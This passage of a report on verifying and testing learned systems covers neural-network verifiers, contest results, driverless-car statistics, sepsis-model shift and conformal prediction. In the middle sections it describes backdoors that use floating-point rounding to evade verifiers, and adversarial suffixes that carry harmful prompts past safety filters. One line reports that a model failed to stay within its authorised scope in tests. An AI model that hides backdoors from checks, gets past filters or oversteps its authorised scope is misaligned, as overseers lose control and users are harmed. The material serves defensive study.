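A verifier can also reach this result without splitting if it keeps track of formulas instead of ranges. Write s for x₁ − x₂. Between −1 and 1, max(0, s) never rises above the straight line (s + 1)/2, which joins its end points. Similarly, max(0, −s) never rises above (1 − s)/2. Adding the two lines gives

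(s + 1)/2 + (1 − s)/2 = 1,

because the s terms cancel. This method, linear bound propagation, underlies the best current tools. A straight line can't follow a bend exactly, however, so each line overestimates slightly. In a deep network the excess builds up from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to prove anything.

The tool then has to split into cases after all, but only for the undecided units, whose sum could be positive or negative somewhere in the range under study. Each has two cases, so n undecided units can give 2ⁿ combinations, which is a 91-digit number when n is 300.

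Branch-and-bound tries to avoid checking every combination. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem. If these are inconclusive, it splits one undecided unit, or one input range, into two and computes new bounds for each half. It drops any half in which the bounds prove the property and keeps splitting the rest. If every branch is proved after ten splits, the verifier has handled 1,024 subproblems without checking the remaining combinations. One split may also decide several units at once, as in the example, where two units needed only two cases instead of four. The subproblems are largely independent, so a graphics processor can work on thousands of them at once. Most tools also search for a counterexample at the start, because a single one disproves the property.

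### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Much of this research goes back to *Reluplex*, which Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published in 2017. Their program extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It begins with values that may violate some of the ReLU formulas and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

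They tried it on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Engineers had stored the advice in a lookup table so large that they doubted it would fit on certified aircraft hardware, so they were exploring neural networks as a compact replacement. Ladner and colleagues, whose contest still uses these networks, describe 45 of them, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft and gives a score to each of five possible advisories, such as a weak left turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

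Katz's team checked ten properties. One was that the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The team proved some properties and found inputs that violated others. Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The contest now allows 116 seconds for each check.

Engineers could write such properties because all five inputs have a physical meaning. Nobody could write a comparable requirement in terms of a camera's pixels. Even so, the proofs cover only the advice at a single moment, while whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond to them. Researchers treat this as a separate problem, called closed-loop verification, which some of the contest's tools can also handle.

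Katz's team also showed that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out takes exponentially long on the worst networks. Test problems that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built for the contest illustrate the reasoning with similar constructions. Each starts with a logical formula containing up to 100 true-or-false variables and turns it into a network with one input per variable. Half of the network computes the formula, and the other half rejects any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. The output can reach 1 only if some combination of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also quickly solve logic puzzles of this type, and computer scientists have spent half a century looking for such a method without success.

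A worst case may not be typical, as KB-Reducer's users found with their rule bases. For networks, the contest gives some idea of how often hard cases come up.

### What the tools can prove today

Each problem in the contest, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the July 2025 results, and Ladner and colleagues report the July 2026 results. α,β-CROWN, a tool developed mainly at the University of Illinois, won both times. The figures below are for the main track.

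| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Sets of test problems | 16 | 24 |
| Instances settled by the winner | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| of these, properties proved | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| of these, counterexamples found | 1,082 | 1,182 |

The winner settled 94 percent of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 main track. That share depends heavily on which instances people submit, so it doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. Proposers choose networks and time limits that give the tools a chance of success, and the competing teams vote on which sets count towards the main track. The winning team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 sets. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, settled 46 percent of the instances.

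The sizes of the networks can also be misleading. They range from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest network, VGG-16, has only 18 instances in the contest, and some of those change a single pixel. Several other large networks have very few inputs. One has up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input range into small squares and treat each one separately. Vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, appear in three of the sets, but in two of these the networks have only four or five inputs. The third set has two that take whole pictures, but they have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, and they classify only about 60 percent of small photographs correctly.

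Six networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed in 2026 are more informative. He trained them with recent methods that make networks easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. These are the results for the narrower network of each pair:

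| Pictures | Allowed change (ε) | Classified correctly | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Proofs covered only about a third of the pictures for a change of eight brightness steps out of 255, which people would hardly notice. The networks trained for the larger change also made many more mistakes on unaltered pictures, so a developer who wants these guarantees currently has to accept a much less accurate network. Few buyers of a pedestrian detector would accept that. The tool ran out of time on 5 percent of the pictures across all six networks, and on 14 percent for one of the wider networks.

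Verifiers can also be wrong. In 2026 eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, did so 94 times while settling 2,637 instances, and a newcomer, Agate, did so 955 times, in part because a last-minute bug had spoiled its counterexamples. These counts include both false counterexamples, which do little harm, and false proofs. False proofs are more dangerous because no test for them is as simple as running the network on a supposed counterexample to see whether anything goes wrong.

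The organisers don't generally know the right answers either. They mostly detect a false proof when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so an error that every tool shares can go unnoticed. To catch such errors, some sets of problems include networks whose answers the proposer already knows, such as Manino's logic puzzles. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that a simpler, independent program can check. Such proofs would also help with tools like the 2026 runner-up, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It settled 92 percent of the instances without a recorded error, but its users have to trust a complicated program that a language model largely wrote.

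### Proofs about real numbers, computers that round

Verifiers normally prove things about a network's formula, assuming exact arithmetic. But computers round, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many circuits, and the order of addition can vary with the hardware, the software library or the number of pictures in a batch.

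Szász and colleagues used this to hide backdoors from verifiers. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits and added a unit that computes a sum like the one above, using 2²⁴, where the 32-bit format runs out of digits. The unit outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and they connected it so that one of these values makes the network misclassify. One version classified 98.11 percent of the test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. Another version depended on the order of summation. On the same graphics processor with the same software, it classified 98.11 percent correctly when it processed ten pictures at a time and 0.11 percent when it processed them one at a time.

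The team then ran eight well-known verifiers on these networks. All eight detected the easiest of three order-dependent backdoors, and four detected the next easiest, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck. None detected the hardest one or the backdoor that depended on precision. A verifier could therefore certify a network as robust even though it fails on nearly every picture when it runs on a different computer.

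An attacker would have to supply the network and know something about where it will run, so these results don't mean that untampered networks fail in this way. The hardest backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments tested. But the precision backdoor did activate, and many developers start from networks that someone else trained.

Milder versions of the problem occur without any attacker. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers had not seen this in earlier contests. They scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid and contradicted more of the claimed proofs. Errors recorded for CORA, a tool from Munich, rose from 2 to 20.

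The 2026 organisers recognised that a tolerance changes what is being checked, because a property that holds exactly can fail when relaxed slightly. A counterexample must now satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The rule settles the scoring but can't establish what a network will do on someone else's computer.

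Other researchers have started to address the rounded computation itself. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with certificates based on a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. If the winning class leads by 3 points and the lead can shrink by at most 2 points per unit of distance from the original input, the classification cannot change within a distance of 1.5. Rounding can reduce that lead, so a certificate for a real computer has to allow for it. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* instead uses mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for problems that combine continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices. The makers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say that their tool accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but it was not among the eight that Szász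 and colleagues tested.

Szász and colleagues expect any real solution to need strong assumptions about the computer. If the installed network always adds its numbers in the same order, a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding can give a sound result. Fixing the order rules out much of the parallel processing that makes large networks fast, but that would probably be acceptable for something as small as an ACAS Xu network.

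### Language models and interpretability

No published proof appears to show that a large language model in general use will never give some dangerous kind of answer. The obstacles from the start of this section all apply here, usually more severely. People disagree about what a harmful answer is, and few would try to define one formally. The smallest language models with billions of weights are over ten thousand times the size of the two vision transformers that classify photographs in the contest. Text also has no natural ε, since deleting the word "not" is a tiny edit that ought to change the answer. And because these models usually pick words partly at random, a proof would have to cover every possible continuation or limit the probability of a dangerous one.

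Most proofs about text concern small classifiers, showing for example that replacing words with listed synonyms won't change how a film review is classified. The contest's language problems are similar. They use two networks, one that detects when people ask whether they are talking to a robot and one that handles medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 weights classifies the result. The verifier checks a box of numerical values large enough to contain several paraphrases of one sentence. The proof covers every point in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside. The proof does not cover the language model itself. The George Mason University team behind NeuralSAT has begun work on larger models with a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle describes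 it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

Some guarantees don't require anyone to look inside the model. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who adds a string of nonsense to the end of a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The method runs the filter on the full request and on copies with the last word removed, then the last two, and so on up to a fixed limit. It blocks the request if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more words than the limit, one version is the original request, so the method blocks the disguised request whenever the filter would have flagged the original. The proof doesn't show how often the filter recognises a harmful request without an added string. Checking extra copies also gives the filter more chances to block a harmless request.

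Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network produces its outputs, might eventually identify parts of a network that can be checked. If researchers could show that a certain group of units implements a certain rule, they could trace a requirement to that group. Berghoff and colleagues report that methods for explaining a network's decisions have often exposed faults that extensive testing had missed. But finding a fault is much easier than proving that none remain. Explaining how a model answered one question doesn't establish how it will answer another, and the explanation may be only approximately right.

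In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, worked out how the models did it, and used this understanding to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. Without any understanding of the model, a proof has to try every input. Greater understanding allowed shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. But the weights of even these small models contained small irregularities that no explanation accounted for. A proof has to allow for the worst case for each irregularity, and these allowances add up as they pass through the network. The researchers regard this as a key obstacle to extending the method.

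## How well can tests predict what a learned system will do?

Developers can rarely prove much about a learned system, so they test it on held-out cases and expect similar results in use. Statisticians can calculate how far off a test result may be if the cases the system meets in use come from the same source as the test cases.

Suppose the clinic's fitted model matches the doctors' decisions for 190 of its 200 held-out patients, or 95 percent. If those patients are a random sample of the people the clinic will treat, the long-run rate of agreement is probably between about 91 and 97 percent. This calculation doesn't depend on how the program works, so the same calculation applies to the written rules.

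Developers can easily break its conditions without noticing. If the 200 cases come from 20 patients who each made ten visits, they carry much less information than cases from 200 different patients would. If a developer tries 20 versions of the model on the same test set and keeps the best, that version's score is probably partly luck. The labels also have to be correct, and in many test sets some are wrong.

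### Failures too rare to count

Now suppose the model makes no errors at all on the test patients. Its true error rate may still not be zero. If the chance of an error on any one patient is p, the chance of n patients in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the p at which such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

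(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a program makes no errors on n test cases, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and notes that it works for more than 30 cases. If a program makes no errors on 200 patients, the limit is 1.5 percent, so a clinic that uses it to treat 10,000 patients a year could still see 150 errors a year. A single error in the test would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

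In civil aviation, the target for some critical equipment is no more than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁹ gives n = 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than three centuries to log that many hours.

This difficulty applies to all software, not just machine learning. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, showed this in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

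Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on how one program's failure rate fell as programmers removed its bugs. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Systems that receive inputs less often can be tested to the same target in less time. A program that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of continuous testing. The clinic program is roughly of this kind, but testing it for that long would require over 400 million invented patients, and somebody would have to know the right dose for each one.

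Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also examining other evidence, such as good engineering practice and backup systems. Combining the evidence supported stronger claims, but these often still fell several orders of magnitude short of what was required. They revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found it still held. Faster computers allowed much longer simulated tests, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulator and the program that checked the results. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail no more than once in 10⁹ demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for an earlier plant, Sizewell B.

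Littlewood and Strigini argue that no single numerical limit applies to all software, since some protection systems could be a few lines of code. They also point out that careful design and formal proof are evidence that a program has no faults, which is different from evidence that it fails at some low rate. Developers of a small rule base can hope to show that it has no faults, but a network that misclassifies 5 percent of its test pictures is already known to have them, so its developers can only count failures.

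### Driverless cars on public roads

Counting failures is more practical for driverless cars. Their developers mostly try to show that the cars are safer than human drivers, who crash often enough for researchers to measure the difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared the crash rates of human drivers and the robotaxi company Waymo. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

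Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. At the human rate there would have been about 200. Chance could plausibly shift a count of 64 to between about 49 and 82, so it can't explain the gap. The reduction ranged from 35 percent in San Francisco to 76 percent in Phoenix. In Austin the crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate, but the cars had driven relatively little there.

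In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless travel with human benchmarks. The peer-reviewed study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo (2026) reports 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles, but these newer figures have not gone through the same review.

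These are good results, but they apply only to the roads where the cars drove. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and that freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be injured in a collision.

A preprint by Jang (2026), *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates how much of the difference in injury rates between driverless and human-driven car crashes is due to some driverless cars being empty. Among fairly severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference. This correction is rough because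 cars with passengers may travel on different routes and at different times from empty ones. It applies to the severity of crashes and doesn't change the finding that driverless cars crash less often.

Death rates are much harder to measure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning as the rule of three to the American death rate for 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher. Waymo's 220 million miles would be too few, even with no deaths.

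The miles also come from a series of software versions. Miles driven by an old version are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the update left the car's behaviour unchanged, and retraining can change behaviour in unexpected places. Crash counts can also miss a repeated mistake that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In late 2025, for example, Waymo issued a recall to correct software that had let its cars drive past stopped school buses.

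### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. A hospital may treat older patients than the one that supplied the training records, or a laboratory may replace its equipment. The test score then measures the model's performance on data unlike the data it now receives.

A program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became the standard example. Epic, an American company that sells hospital record systems, fitted the model to records from three health systems. The model is a weighted formula like the clinic's, but with many more inputs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it on 38,455 hospital stays.

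The researchers' main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan the model achieved 0.63. At the alert level they examined, it flagged 18 percent of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

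Other factors besides the change of hospital probably contributed. Wong's team defined sepsis differently from Epic, and some of the model's inputs, such as orders for antibiotics, reflected what doctors already suspected. A later Michigan study found that the model ranked patients well when researchers counted its scores from the whole hospital stay, but little better than chance when they counted only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A model can thus score well on a test because its inputs reflect doctors' suspicions, even if it gives them little early warning. The health news site STAT reported that in 2022 Epic revised the model to rely less on antibiotic orders, changed its definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

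The pandemic provided a cleaner example of shift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts because patients with Covid-19 were setting off too many. Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts across 24 American hospitals rose by 43 percent, even though the model's weights had not changed and the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients.

*Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius, 2019) therefore argues that held-out data must match the conditions of use, and that developers have to keep monitoring a model after releasing it. Monitoring is difficult because data from daily use usually arrive without the correct answers. A hospital can see at once that alerts have increased, but may need months of chart review to learn whether accuracy has fallen. The paper adds that much ordinary software works adequately without this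 kind of monitoring. The thyroid alert in Boston shows that a rule base can need it too, since the hospital's new drug code changed the incoming data.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can get the same test score for different reasons. Suppose the clinic's current drug always lowers white cells and platelets together, so that every patient with a white-cell count below 3 also has a platelet count below 100. One developer fits a model that uses only white cells, with the score z = 12 − 4W. Another fits a model that uses only platelets, with z = 10 − 0.1P. The two models agree on every held-out patient, so the test results give no reason to choose one over the other.

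The clinic then introduces a drug that harms platelets but spares white cells. A patient arrives with a white-cell count of 5 and a platelet count of 50. The first model outputs a score of −8, which means the full dose. The second outputs a score of 5, which means a reduced dose. The models had differed from the start, and the new drug exposed the difference.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, named this problem underspecification in a paper first released in 2020. Several models can fit the training data and score equally well on the test, and chance during training determines which one the developer gets. The team trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in their random starting points. The copies were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test, but their accuracy varied many times more on pixelated versions of the pictures.

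The researchers found the same pattern in networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Networks with similar test scores performed noticeably differently on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A hospital that bought one of these networks could not have told from the test score whether it was among the better ones for that camera.

More test cases from the same source wouldn't help, because the models agree on those. Developers need separate tests for the behaviour they care about, such as tests on photographs from each camera the hospital owns. To write them, developers have to decide in advance what matters, which amounts to writing part of the specification that training was supposed to make unnecessary. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes a related gap in safety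 standards. A learned system may work as trained and still not do what its developers intended. In an expert system, the person who writes a rule about platelets has chosen to use them, and colleagues can ask why.

### Asking the same question twice

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the word or word fragment with the highest score, so the same question should give the same answer every time.

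Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, the setting at which they always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with one description of the physicist's birthplace and eight with another. Once two answers differ by a word, everything after that word can differ too, because the model takes its own earlier text as input.

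A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding, which Szász and colleagues also exploited to hide backdoors. Adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and when two words have nearly equal scores, that can change which one the model picks. Horace He's team found that the operations repeat exactly when the processor handles the same batch of requests, although many engineers had blamed circuits that finish their work in an unpredictable order. But a busy server groups requests from different users, and the processor splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

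The team rewrote the operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical, but the new operations were slower. In a trial with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix.

This makes a failure much easier to investigate, because an engineer can reproduce it. But it doesn't let anyone predict the answer to a new question, or to the same question in different words.

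### Average success and dependable success

Agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in consistency. For example, two agents could each complete 75 percent of their attempts at 100 office tasks. One might always succeed at the same 75 tasks and always fail at the other 25, while the other might succeed in three out of four attempts at every task. On Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency, the first would score 1 and the second 0.25.

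An office could use the first agent by giving people the 25 tasks it can't do, but the office would have to check everything the second agent did. If the second agent's attempts are independent, its chance of completing the same task correctly five days in a row is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent.

Rabanser and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that newer models had improved much less in reliability than in accuracy. Developers have since released stronger models, but measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, suggest that the newest ones are still much more dependable on short tasks than on long ones.

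METR measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by timing skilled people on them. It then records how often an agent completes tasks of each length and fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In May 2026, it estimated that this length was at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For an 80 percent success rate, the length was about 3 hours. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

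A curve through those two points would reach 99 percent only for tasks that take a person about four minutes. Nobody has measured this, and the true curve may have a different shape so far from the data. Still, the calculation illustrates why an impressive figure at 50 percent is little help in judging whether someone can leave an agent unsupervised.

Success rates also don't measure what an agent does while completing a task. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

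### Measuring doubt

A system that sometimes fails is easier to rely on if it flags the cases it is likely to get wrong. Calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and its actual success rate, is one way to check this, but it isn't enough. If doctors reduce the dose for 30 percent of patients, a program that prints "30 percent" for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which patients are likely to need a lower dose. Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University reported in 2017 that the image networks of the time, though accurate, were often badly overconfident. They corrected much of this by dividing a network's scores by a single number chosen using held-out cases.

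Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s, has a program give a list of answers instead of one. The list is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least, say, 90 percent of the time, even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate.

The clinic could set aside 99 past patients whom it had not used for training. For each one, it would calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the action the doctor took. It would sort the 99 scores from low to high and take the 90th, which might be 0.62. For a new patient, the program would list every action with an error score of 0.62 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.38.

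| Probability of "reduce" | Probability of "full dose" | Program's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.35 | reduce |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | reduce, full dose |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | full dose |

The second patient's list contains both actions, so a doctor should decide.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the new error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the list contains the action the doctor would choose. More generally, with n patients set aside and a permitted error rate α, the program uses the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

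P(the list contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument assumes only exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 patients is equally likely. It requires no knowledge of the model's weights or the diseases, and the technique works on any model.

The guarantee is also an average over all patients. It allows 10 percent of lists to be wrong, and those could all belong to patients like the third one in the table, who has a white-cell count of 2.0 and plentiful platelets. The full dose is a mistake for this patient, but the program lists only the full dose, with no indication that it might be wrong. A list counts as right if it agrees with the clinic's doctors, who may be mistaken themselves.

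Shift breaks the guarantee because the new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. For example, after the laboratory changes its platelet units, the model puts every patient's chance of a reduction at practically zero, so the program lists only the full dose. If the doctors would have reduced the dose for 30 percent of these patients, the lists are right 70 percent of the time, but the clinic still believes they are right at least 90 percent of the time.

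Statisticians have found partial remedies. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, if developers know how the past and new cases differ. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed lengthening the lists after errors and shortening them after successes. Their method keeps the long-run error rate near its target even when the data change, but developers must learn the right answer soon after each prediction. A hospital might learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

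### Mistakes that repeat exactly

The clinic's written rules have no such variation, because they give the same advice for the same two counts until somebody edits them. They are also much easier to test. Anyone can read that the advice changes only at a white-cell count of 3 and a platelet count of 100, so a few test patients on either side of those values are enough to check the whole program against the doctor's thresholds. For a network, a correct answer at one point is much weaker evidence about the points nearby. The rules' advantage shrinks as a rule base grows and its rules begin to interact, as happened in ONCOCIN, which had thousands of paths.

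A system that follows fixed rules also repeats its mistakes exactly. If the doctor dictated a white-cell threshold of 2 when it should have been 3, every patient with a count of 2.5 and normal platelets gets the full dose. Doctors working from memory would make mistakes too, but probably different ones with different patients. Robodebt applied the same faulty income averaging to people across Australia. Once someone notices such an error, it is easy to reproduce, and correcting one rule can stop it for everybody.

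An expert system's mistake may take longer to recognise, because running the rules again gives the same answer. Users can ask a language model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. This catches only some mistakes, since a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

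## How does the quality of the data affect each kind of system?

When a written rule is wrong, it is usually because an expert made a mistake or a knowledge engineer misunderstood the expert. A fitted model can be wrong because of any of the thousands of records it was trained on.

### Mistakes in interviews and mistakes in records

Suppose the clinic's doctor tells the knowledge engineer to reduce the dose when platelets fall below 80, but has always reduced it below 100. People often describe their own skill inaccurately, and the engineer has no reason to object. The program then recommends the full dose for patients with normal white cell counts and platelet counts between 80 and 100. Once a colleague notices the error, the engineer can correct that one line without changing the advice for other patients.

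Errors can get into the fitted model in at least three ways. The clinic may have sampled the wrong patients, for example by leaving out those who became too ill to return. A clerk may have entered the wrong label. Or the label may be a proxy, something easy to record that stands in for what the clinic wants to know. The clinic's labels are proxies because they record what the doctor did, which may not have been best for the patient.

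A mistake from any source ends up in the model's weights, which affect every patient's score. To fix it, the clinic has to identify the records that caused it, which may not be possible, then correct them and retrain the model.

Scattered errors do less harm than systematic ones. If the doctors always reduced the dose for a certain type of patient and a clerk got 10 percent of those labels wrong at random, 90 percent would still be correct, and a fitted model would probably still advise a reduction. But if the clerk mislabelled every patient from the Thursday clinic, and those patients had a different cancer from the rest, the model would learn the wrong dose for that cancer. Berghoff and colleagues report that up to 30 percent of the labels in some datasets are wrong.

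A poor proxy can do harm even if every record is accurate. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used predicted medical costs as a proxy for how ill each patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that closing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those picked automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The program predicted costs well, so testing its cost predictions would not have exposed the problem.

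### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of misleading medical data comes from an American project of the mid-1990s, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes and builds on. The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

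Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, their area under the curve was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the kind of weighted formula that the clinic's fitted model uses. The researchers also tried a program that learned if-then rules from the data. Its rules were less accurate, but people could read them. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

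In the records, patients with both asthma and pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent them home, even though their risk would have been much higher without that treatment.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew of possible repairs, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For instance, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care. They went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because anyone could correct it by changing one weight.

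Two decades later, Caruana's team fitted a more flexible readable model to records of 14,199 patients from the project, of whom about 11 percent had died. The model adds up a separate contribution from each of 46 findings, plus contributions from ten pairs of findings:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve or a small map that a doctor can look at. The score converts to a probability the same way as the clinic model's z. With a baseline of −2.2, a patient whose other contributions cancel out has a 10 percent risk. If the asthma term were −0.5 (an invented figure), the risk would fall to 6 percent. A doctor who thinks this drop is wrong can set the term to zero, which restores 10 percent, or to +0.5, which gives 15 percent.

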